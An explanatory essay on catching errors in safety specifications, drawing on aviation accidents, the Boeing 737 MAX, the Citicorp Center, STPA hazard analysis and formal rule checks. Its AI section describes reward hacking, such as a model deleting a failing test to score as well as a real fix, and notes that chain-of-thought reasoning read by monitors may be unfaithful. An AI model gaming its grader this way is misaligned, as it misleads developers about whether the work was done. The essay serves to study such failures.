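# Finding Errors in a Safety Specification Before They Cause Harm

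## What a safety specification is, and how it can be wrong while every test passes

A safety specification states what a system must not do and the assumptions under which meeting that requirement should keep people safe. Engineers write one for almost any machine that can injure or kill, from flight computers to radiotherapy equipment. *What was Said, What was not Said* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that in the process industry, the international standard IEC 61511 sets out the content and quality of a "safety requirements specification", which a plant's safety instrumented systems (broadly, the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state) must conform to. In other industries, the same content is spread across requirements documents, hazard analyses and operating manuals, and some of it is never written down.

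A specification error is a fault in a safety specification or its assumptions that allows a system to satisfy the specification and still cause harm. Such errors are hard to find early because most routine checks test whether the system meets the specification.

### The basic terms

An assumption is a claim about the environment, the users or the system itself on which the safety argument depends. A safety case is the argument written out: a document that sets out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began in the UK after inquiries into petrochemical disasters, according to Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, who proposes putting the core of a safety case in the form of a theorem:

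A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system, R is the requirement it should meet, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, and ⊢ means "proves". Even if the proof is correct, the argument can fail in two ways. One of the assumptions may be false in the world, or the system may meet R and people may still be harmed because R was the wrong requirement.

Both have happened in flight. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild excursions because the unit that supplies motion data to its autopilot had restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. Earlier that year, on 8 February, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe when the tanks feeding them ran dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers on that aircraft manage the fuel pumps, and the healthier of the two sends the commands.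 Both had known faults that day, which the rules allowed for flight, but the healthier one could not send anything. It worked out the correct commands, but the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed off because the computers had not signalled that both had failed. Rushby traces this incident to faulty requirements and concludes that checking the computers against their low-level requirements would not have detected the problem.

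Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification is the right one. Certification has put much more effort into verification. Rushby notes that DO-178B, the guideline for airborne software, aims to establish that the delivered software matches its requirements exactly, not that it is safe. He adds that the guideline seems very effective at establishing that match. But accidents can happen even when no component fails. *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (2009), which builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes accidents caused by hazardous interactions among components that each satisfy their own requirements.

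An anomaly is an observation of a running system that the safety model did not predict, whether or not it is dangerous. A tester who finds some heaters on when the tester expected them to be off has found an anomaly, which may be harmless. The spacecraft problem reports that Lutz and Mikulski studied in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* cover anomalies in this wide sense, because staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory file a report on any behaviour they did not expect, even if the software turns out to be right. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, because of chance or a remaining safeguard. The A340's empty tanks were a near miss because the plane still landed at Amsterdam.

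### Why a test derived from the specification cannot reveal an error in it

*Chapter 33. Control*, in the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, gives a simple example. A site relied on a water supply for firefighting, and its pressure was normally high enough. If the pressure fell, an alarm would sound and staff would bring in an alternative supply. Then someone shut off the water by mistake. The water trapped in the line kept its pressure, so the alarm did not sound.

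The specification for that alarm amounts to one sentence: sound when the pressure is low. A tester following it will lower the pressure and check that the alarm sounds, then restore the pressure and check that the alarm stops. The alarm passes this test, and it would also have passed on the day of the mistake, because the pressure was high and the alarm was correctly silent under the specification. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the specification mentions only pressure. It gives a tester no reason to close a valve, and if a tester had happened to close one, the silent alarm would still have passed.

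The point holds in general. Let P be the set of behaviours that a specification permits, and H the set of behaviours that cause harm in the world as it is. A sound specification keeps the two sets apart. A specification error is an overlap:

P ∩ H ≠ ∅

A test whose pass criterion comes from the specification fails only when a behaviour is outside P. Every behaviour in the overlap is inside P, so none of them can fail such a test, however many tests are run.

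This argument applies to tests that take their pass criterion from the specification. Testing can still reveal specification errors, because a person watching a test may know something the document leaves out. Lutz and Mikulski found that tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers exposed many gaps in the requirements, because testers reported whatever surprised them and because the software was running alongside other components and hardware that behaved in ways nobody had written down. NASA engineer Lorraine Prokop points out in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* that a team that tests only against requirements, or tests only the code that exists, has no obvious way to discover missing code. She recommends feeding the system abnormal and random inputs, and testing with real hardware under conditions as close as possible to flight.

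### The kinds of error

Six kinds of specification error recur in the record, and an example of each follows.

- A missing hazard: the software of the F-22 fighter failed on the aircraft's first deployment in 2007 because of the international date line, a case for which, in Prokop's classification, the code was missing.
- A false assumption about the environment: the first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 after its flight computer crashed in code reused from Ariane 4, which, as *AutoReq* (2017) recounts, relied on assumptions that no longer held.
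- A false assumption about people: a spacecraft component stored commands sent to it while it was off and carried them out on restarting, exactly as required, while a tester in Lutz and Mikulski's study had reasonably expected it to reject them.
- A wrong limit: in 1997 the displays of an American Airlines Airbus A300 went blank while the pilots were recovering from an upset, because the system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and reset itself, and the roll, Rushby notes, was real.
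- A measurable stand-in that parts from the real goal: Mars Polar Lander shut down its landing engine too early in 1999 because its software misinterpreted the signal that stood for touchdown.
- An ambiguous instruction: on one spacecraft "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening or removing it.

A test exposed that false assumption about people before it did any damage, but testing did not expose the assumptions about pilots made for the Boeing 737 MAX.

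The categories overlap. The water alarm used pressure as a stand-in for supply, but the closed valve could also be called a missing hazard. The label matters mainly because it suggests a repair. Someone who sees a bad stand-in will look for a better measurement, such as flow. If they see a missing hazard instead, they will put a lock on the valve, and the alarm may still fail to detect a loss of water from any other cause.

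### How common specification errors are

Safety engineers often quote the finding that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the control system failures in *Out of control* (2003), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. The analysis, unchanged from the first edition of 1995, covers 34 incidents, 12 described at length and 22 in summary. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the other primary causes were changes made after the system entered service (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). The 44% represents about 15 incidents. Even if the 34 were a random sample of all such failures, the true share could still be anywhere from roughly 30% to 60%.

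A larger study, Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993), examined software errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects on two NASA planetary probes. Engineers had found 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo during integration and system testing. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the process that made the mistake likely. About half the faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were functions that were present but did the wrong thing. These faults, like omitted operations and wrong limits, arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved missing requirements. Of the faults involving wrong values in conditions or limits, 73% were safety-related. Lutz concluded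 that safety-related errors tend to start in inadequate requirements, whereas errors without safety consequences more often start in design.

A decade later, Lutz and Mikulski reviewed 326 reports from testing the Mars rovers and 189 reports of the most critical anomalies on seven spacecraft already in flight. Newly discovered or misunderstood requirements accounted for 65 of the testing reports (20%) and 25 of the flight reports (13%). In 27 of the 65 testing reports, the software was right and people were mistaken about what it should do. The same was true of 7 of the 25 flight reports. Most of the other 18 required new flight software, and some required a new operating procedure.

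Other counts also suggest that requirements are a common source of defects, though the counts aren't comparable. Lutz and Mikulski cite a study by Lauesen and Vinter in which about half of 200 defect reports, filed in the months after a product's release, involved requirements, and missing requirements were the most frequent cause. *AutoReq* cites an aerospace project in which incorrect facts about the world accounted for 49% of the requirements errors. Engineers on one Bosch project filed 588 reports of requirements defects in four and a half years, according to *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*. Prokop studied 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace, and attributes 40% to missing code, which includes missing requirements, and only 16% to ordinary programming errors.

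Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because HSE counted incidents, Lutz counted errors caught before they did harm, and the *AutoReq* figure is a share of requirements errors alone. There are also reasons to distrust any sample of known failures, however large.

One bias is selection. HSE compiled its cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, which favours incidents with a clear lesson. Prokop's teams could include only incidents with credible documentation, and a lost spacecraft generates far more of that than a faulty pump. Hindsight is a second bias, since after nearly any accident somebody can name a requirement that would have prevented it. Prokop says her categories are subjective, and her percentages also change with the sample. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), an earlier version, covered 47 incidents and put absent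 code at 36% and causes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen at 20%. With 55 incidents, the figures became 40% and 16%.

Successful verification also raises the share of failures that come from specification errors. Suppose a project begins with 100 coding errors and 20 specification errors, and its tests remove 95 of the coding errors and none of the specification errors. Specification errors rise from a sixth of the total to four-fifths, although their number hasn't changed. So a high share among accidents may partly reflect how good engineers have become at removing other errors. Studies of failures also leave out the specification errors most worth finding, those that have not yet met the circumstances that would expose them. The studies support the narrower claim that specification errors make up a large part of what gets through verification in several kinds of engineering. They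 do not give the probability that a particular specification contains an error.

### What plays the part of the specification for an AI system

Developers train an AI system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and this changes where the specification sits. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, according to probabilities that depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests on code, or another AI model. Over many rounds the process pushes up the expected reward,

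J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x),

where x is the task, y is the attempt, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and r is the grader's score. What the developers want enters this formula only through r. Many models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning in ordinary language that comes before the answer or action. People can read it, and so can a monitor, meaning a program that watches the system and raises an alarm under stated conditions. But the chain of thought is itself an output of the trained model, and nothing guarantees that it is a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

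For an AI model, four things share the role that a specification plays for an aircraft. The first is the reward, or the grader that produces it, which is a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. If a coding task rewards passing tests, deleting a failing test can score as well as repairing the program. Developers call the faulty reward "reward misspecification" and the resulting behaviour "reward hacking". The second is the written rules of behaviour, which cover what the model should refuse and whose instructions it should follow. These can be ambiguous, like any prose instruction. The third is the risk report, in which a developer argues that a model is safe enough to use. It is the nearest thing to a safety case, and it can omit a hazard. The fourth is the assumed limits of the test environment, such as that a model under test cannot reach the internet or alter its own score.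 These are assumptions in the same sense as A₁ to Aₙ, and developers may never have written them down.

Reinforcement learning makes a harmful behaviour more frequent wherever that behaviour earns a high reward and the model produces it even occasionally. Training therefore leads the system towards the overlap between P and H. The water alarm got there by bad luck, since nothing in its design made anyone more likely to close the valve and trap the pressure. Developers who then penalise the visible signs of a fault in the trained system may hide the fault without fixing it.

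Specification errors can be looked for at each stage of a system's life. Before anything runs, a team writes down its assumptions, tries to break them, and then analyses the specification. Once the system is running, the team monitors for model mismatch, a measurable difference between what the safety model predicts and what people observe. In *Copernic Safety*, Faria (2015) compares this to the trouble that astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had with Saturn's observed motion, and surveys monitoring methods that range from detecting a failed component to working around flaws in the requirements themselves. The next stage is reporting near misses, for which aviation and nuclear power provide the models and AI development is new to the practice. Trained systems need separate treatment because training can hide an error and only some checks still work afterwards. Finally, the team searches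 old records for warnings that nobody followed up and estimates how many errors are still undiscovered.

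## Writing down the assumptions and trying to break them

Engineers who list their assumptions from memory will mostly list the ones that already worry them. A hazard analysis is a better start, because engineers work backwards from the harm and identify at each step what has to be true for the harm not to happen.

### Deriving assumptions from a hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that aviation and car engineers use widely. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which no component fails, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives instructions for using it on real projects. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A pilot, a computer or a manager gives commands to a process, and harm follows when a command is wrong for the circumstances. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing requirements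 among the causes that STPA can find.

The analysis has four steps. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies them to automatic emergency braking, in which a car's computer brakes if the driver doesn't.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury in a collision, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. One hazard is being too close to the most important object ahead. Turned around, it becomes a constraint: the car must always keep a safe distance from that object.
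2. Model the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what gives commands to what. The driver is at the top, the brake and throttle controllers are in the middle, and the mechanical parts are at the bottom.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts ask whether it could be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For braking, the answers include failing to brake before an imminent collision and braking hard when nothing is near.
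4. Identify loss scenarios. The analysts ask how each unsafe action could come about, for instance through a false sensor reading, a flawed algorithm or a delayed message.

Most assumptions come to light in the fourth step. Gautham and colleagues describe the cause of an unsafe action as a combination of variables, assumptions about their values, and conditions of the system. Braking at a certain distance may prevent a collision on a dry road and come too late on snow, so the choice of distance contains an assumption about grip. (They then turn such scenarios into monitors that run while the car is driving.)

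The fourth step is also the least mechanical. The third step has a fixed set of questions for every command, but writing a loss scenario takes imagination, and newcomers can get stuck. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can see where the set has gaps.

### What to record, and what to check first

A useful record of assumptions lists, for each one, what depends on it, what observation would refute it, who watches for that observation, and what happens if it occurs. A list of the assumptions alone is of little use, because nobody has to act on it.

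In the example of the firefighting water supply whose alarm measured only pressure, the assumption is that normal pressure means water is available. The decision not to call for an alternative supply depends on it. The site's fire crew could test the assumption every month by opening a hydrant. If they got no steady flow, that would refute the assumption, and they would bring in the alternative supply at once. Deciding in advance which result would refute the assumption makes it harder for people to explain that result away.

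A large system may rest on hundreds of assumptions, so a team has to choose which to check first. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if its negation would significantly change an organisation's plans, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false. In a later book of the same name, Dewar renames the important assumptions "load-bearing" and focuses on those that are also vulnerable. His example is a dinner for two. The assumption that the guest will come is load-bearing whoever the guest is, but it is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday.

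Planners then define a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action for each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold showing that the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain when dinner is planned for the patio. A shaping action, such as repairing an unreliable car, makes the assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car, prepares for its failure. In the record, the signpost corresponds to the refuting observation, and the hedging action is part of what happens next.

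Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future, and they look for changes in the world that could overturn it. But a safety assumption can already be false when someone writes it down. To suit safety work, the method therefore has to count weak evidence, as well as possible change, as a source of vulnerability. An assumption that rests on custom or on two test runs should rank high even if nothing is likely to change.

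There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues, who developed it, write that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they offer its adoption by Army planners as the test. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not stated. In late 2000, for example, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The market turned down before the company had fully considered that possibility. Such examples show that the method finds unstated assumptions, but not how many it misses.

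### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger, repositioned engines made it less stable in some conditions. An angle-of-attack sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. False readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

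The third step of STPA yields at least two unsafe actions for MCAS: it commands nose-down when the nose is not too high, and it repeats the command after the pilots have corrected it. The assumptions in the table come from asking how these actions could happen and why they would not be fatal. The first two columns follow the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The other three reconstruct, with hindsight, what a record could have required.

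| Assumption | What depended on it | What would refute it | Who would watch | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds | The hazard class | A qualified pilot taking much longer in a simulator | Test pilots and human-factors staff | Raise the hazard class, then change the design or the training |
| One angle-of-attack sensor at a time is enough | Protection against false activation | Service records of sensor failures, or a test in which one false reading sets off MCAS | Flight-control engineers | Compare both sensors and switch MCAS off if they disagree |
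| An unwanted activation is at worst "hazardous", one class below "catastrophic" | The use of a single sensor | A plausible crew response that ends in the loss of the aircraft, or any increase in MCAS's power | Safety assessors at Boeing and the regulator | Reopen the safety assessment |

These assumptions depend on one another. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the failure of a single component should not be able to cause a catastrophe. MCAS could therefore rely on one sensor only if that sensor's failure was classified as less than catastrophic, and that classification depended on pilots responding quickly. The safety of using a single sensor thus depended on pilots reacting within four seconds, an assumption that Dewar's ranking would put at the top.

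The four-second figure was poorly supported. Boeing assumed that an unwanted activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and the FAA presumed in its guidance that they would deal with that fault within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification, found no studies to support the guidance.

Boeing had contrary evidence six years before the first crash. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether to keep the failure classified as "hazardous" and trust in training, or to "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would be too slow. Boeing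 kept the "hazardous" classification. Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews react too slowly, but the sessions showed that a professional test pilot can.

On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Such failures were well known. Bloomberg later counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, ground equipment or other causes had damaged these sensors on US aircraft. Boeing's own KC-46 military tanker had a version of MCAS that used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and disengaged when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

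Then, in March 2016, Boeing's managers allowed MCAS to operate at lower speeds, and the most it could move the stabiliser rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing should have rechecked every row of the table after this fourfold increase. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the safety documents, to describe the expanded function.

In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue and was told they probably weren't, although a pilot who fought MCAS could end up badly out of trim. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that no redesign or further flight testing was needed. Boeing's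 engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two uncorrected activations.

None of this changed the design, partly because colleagues answered each doubt with another assumption that nobody had to test. When asked about the sensor, they said the crew would cope. The document that recorded the slow crew also gave four seconds as typical.

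The information also failed to reach people who could have acted on it. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that the FAA received it, and no rule required Boeing to send it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds. Recording the contrary result was not enough, because nobody was responsible for it and there was no agreement on what should happen in response.

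Boeing had a financial incentive not to re-examine its assumptions about MCAS. A main goal of the programme was to avoid simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737 to the MAX. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Raising its hazard class would probably have drawn the same attention.

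The committee's account has its own bias. The majority party's staff wrote it, and they chose the warnings from about 600,000 pages already knowing which ones had mattered. Any large project produces many worried emails about things that turn out fine. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the expanded range many times, and a draft FAA review found no breach of the rules. But the ten-second result doesn't depend on hindsight, because the engineer who reported it saw at the time that it might change the hazard class.

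### Ways of attacking the list

In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them, which makes it easier to raise doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. The team working on MCAS could have been asked to imagine that MCAS had caused a 737 MAX to crash in its second year of service, and to explain how it happened.

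The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) reported experiments on the number and kind of reasons people gave for an outcome, not on whether the reasons were right. Being told that the outcome was certain affected those reasons, but looking back instead of forward had little effect of its own. Klein cited these experiments in 2007 when he wrote that imagining an event as past improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for an outcome by 30%. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan for a flu epidemic and found that it lowered people's confidence the most. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the result doesn't show that a premortem finds more real faults.

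In eliminative argumentation, the team writing a safety case records under each claim every reason it can think of to doubt it, and grows more confident as evidence removes those reasons. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (a different Klein) set out the method in a 2015 report for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The doubts take three forms. For example, the claim that pilots respond to MCAS in four seconds may be false, as the slow test pilot's response suggested. The evidence for it may be unsound, because Boeing ran those simulator assessments only in tightening turns and not in recoveries from a dive. Even if the evidence is sound, the inference from it may be bad, because airline crews may respond more slowly than test pilots.

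The method expresses confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number raised. This fraction can mislead, because the one doubt left out of ten may be fatal, and a team that thinks of only two doubts can easily reach a perfect score. Support for the method comes mainly from engineers' accounts of using it, which show that it is workable but not that it finds more errors than an ordinary review.

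Outsiders can help because they don't share the team's habits. Dewar suggests giving them the list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add obvious ones the planners missed. Experiments give some support to organised dissent. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups or individuals given a devil's advocate made better decisions than those given only an expert's recommendation. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing the part. Both lines of research used laboratory tasks, which are very different from certifying an aircraft, but they suggest that a team should look for a reviewer who actually doubts the design before assigning someone to play devil's advocate.

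Outsiders also need the right information. The FAA's certification of the MAX produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features, and none was specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed that FAA staff would probably have required one if they had been fully informed, and that it would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control.

### The Citicorp Center

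An outsider's question led to emergency repairs on a Manhattan skyscraper in 1978, before anything had failed. The 59-storey Citicorp Center stood on columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. Diane Hartley, an undergraduate writing her thesis, called the chief engineer, William LeMessurier, to ask about winds striking the building's corners. NIST's *Blown Away* recounts that he replied that the city's building code required designers to consider only winds striking the flat faces.

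His reply was correct about the code but did not settle whether the building was safe. LeMessurier went back to the wind-tunnel results and concluded that corner winds endangered the tower. Workers secretly strengthened its diagonal braces at night while tenants continued to use the offices. Hurricane Ella approached on 1 September with the repairs unfinished, then turned away. The public learned of the episode only in 1995, from an article in the *New Yorker*.

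The assumption may have been true all along, though engineers still tell the story as a model of questioning one in time. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019), a study done at NIST, the US standards institute, analysed a similar tower using pressures measured at hundreds of points on a wind-tunnel model. The greatest overturning moment, the turning force that would topple the building, was 6.58 giganewton-metres in face winds and 4.35 in corner winds. The most heavily loaded member examined reached 99.7% of its design limit in face winds and 68.7% in corner winds. Corner winds also put 20% to 30% less force on the legs. *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads* (Duthinh, 2020) concluded that the load combinations behind the alarm were too unlikely to matter in practice.

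These results do not prove that the real building was safe. Park and colleagues lacked a complete set of blueprints and had to choose the sizes of the structural members themselves. Their wind data came from a model standing alone in open terrain, whereas the real tower had neighbours. The original wind-tunnel results remain confidential. NIST concluded only that the building was safe in corner winds if it was safe in face winds. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, reports that some of LeMessurier's close collaborators have said the building had more defects than the *New Yorker* described.

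Strengthening the tower was still a reasonable decision in 1978, when a wrong guess could have cost many lives and nobody could yet do the modern calculation. But the doubt deserved as much scrutiny as the assumption. NIST argues that even the measurements available in the 1970s should have shown that face winds governed the design. If LeMessurier believed the code was wrong about corner winds, he also had reason to think other towers built to it might be in danger, but Engineers Ireland notes that he did not try to have it changed. A record of assumptions should therefore list everything that depends on each one, including other people's systems.

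### Testing the written rules for AI models

Written rules for an AI model also rest on assumptions, including that the model can follow every rule at once and that different readers will understand the rules the same way. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

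The researchers began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. In other versions of these requests, the user strongly favored one of the values. In one request, the user wanted a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. More than 410,000 requests remained after filtering.

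Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale running from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it. An automated step then placed each answer on the scale. The disagreement on a request x among a set of models M is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD{ rᵢᵛ : i ∈ M }

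Here rᵢᵛ is model i's score on value v. If five models score 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2 on one value, the standard deviation is about 2.0. The researchers treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence about OpenAI's rules, because each company trains its models differently. Disagreement among the five OpenAI models in the study is more informative, since OpenAI trained all of them to follow the same document. If their answers differ, the document may be unclear. If their answers differ widely and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules.

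To test this, three AI judges read the whole Model Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied, with "ambiguous" counting as a failure. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models failed on 1.1%. Among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, they all failed on 5.1%. The rate rose with the degree of disagreement, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

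Reading the flagged cases revealed different kinds of faults. Some requests had both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one, so answering broke a safety rule while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. In other cases, the rules had gaps. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some models suggested safer forms of self-protection and others offered no alternative, yet the judges found all the answers equally compliant.

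The judges are the study's weakest part. Any two of them agreed on about 72% of answers on average, but given how often each found fault, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. The usual correction for chance gives

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The voting rule matters a great deal as well. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models fail jumps from 9.7% to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disagreements to unclear wording in the rules, after checking cases themselves. That is plausible, but human readers outside the team would be a better test.

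The study also covers only one company's rules, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Many of the published examples concern helpfulness or neutrality rather than serious harm, and the models writing the requests refused to produce many of the most dangerous ones. Disagreement among the models is therefore an easy way to choose which passages people should read first, but a poor measure of how many faults the rules contain. It can also miss faults that all the models share. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, only the compliance check exposed that conflict.

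### Assumptions that nobody noticed making

The main weakness of all this work is that a list cannot contain an assumption nobody noticed making. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar explains that when a plan succeeds, its assumptions become part of standard procedure, and after a while nobody thinks to question them. At Anthropic, contractors' traffic went unfiltered because of an assumption nobody had listed. STPA's fixed questions and a stubborn outsider can reveal some of these assumptions, but a longer list does not prove that few are missing.

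Boeing knew it was making an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. That assumption relied on another, that the pilots would have only one problem to deal with. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also shook the control column and falsified the displayed speed and altitude. The US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had considered the combined effect of these warnings. The NTSB also compared the two accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS activated and the crew landed safely. The three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB called for better tools to validate assumptions about pilots.

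## Checking the specification by analysis before the system runs

Only tests with pilots could have corrected Boeing's assumption about reaction times. Other specification errors are visible in the rules themselves, and a computer can search for them before anyone builds the system. Engineers first write the rules in a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning. They also write a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A program called a solver then searches the model for a sequence of events that breaks a rule. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the model always follows the rules. Engineers call this process formal verification.

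Proving that a system follows a rule gives no protection if the rule is wrong, so engineers need to check the rules too. They can run four checks in order: consistency, completeness, vacuity and mutation.

### Four checks on a braking rule

Suppose a car company writes two rules for automatic emergency braking. Time to collision is the measured distance to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it.

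1. If the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, full braking follows.
2. While the driver is pressing the accelerator, the system does not brake.

A consistency check looks for a situation in which no design could obey all the rules. Here the solver finds one in which a driver mistakenly keeps pressing the accelerator as the car approaches a stationary lorry. Rule 1 requires braking and rule 2 forbids it. The company decides that rule 1 takes priority. Without the check, a programmer might have settled the conflict by accident through the order of two lines of code. Contradictory rules also make any later proof that relies on them worthless, because a contradiction implies every conclusion, including false ones.

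A completeness check asks whether every input falls under some rule. If C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions in the rules, the solver looks for a state in which this statement is false:

C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ

The analysis finds two cases that neither rule covers. The first is when the road is clear and the driver's foot is off the accelerator, so a design that brakes hard on an empty motorway would pass. The second is when dirt covers the sensor and there is no measurement. The company adds two more rules.

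3. If the time to collision is 1.5 seconds or more, the system does not start to brake.
4. If there is no measurement, the system warns the driver and does not brake.

The solver checks only the inputs that the engineers described to it. If they never considered a sensor that freezes and repeats its last reading, the check will not reveal the omission. Heimdahl and Leveson automated the checks for consistency and completeness in the 1990s and tried them on the requirements for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision.

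The company now tests its design against rule 1 in the model, and the design passes. A vacuity check determines whether the design passed only because the rule's condition never arose. In logic, "if C then A" is true whenever C is false. Suppose the engineers simplified the traffic in their model so that no car ahead ever brakes hard. The time to collision then never falls below two seconds, and rule 1 would hold even with the brakes disconnected. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives a similar example from computing, where a rule requires an acknowledgement after every request and holds because nothing ever sends a request.

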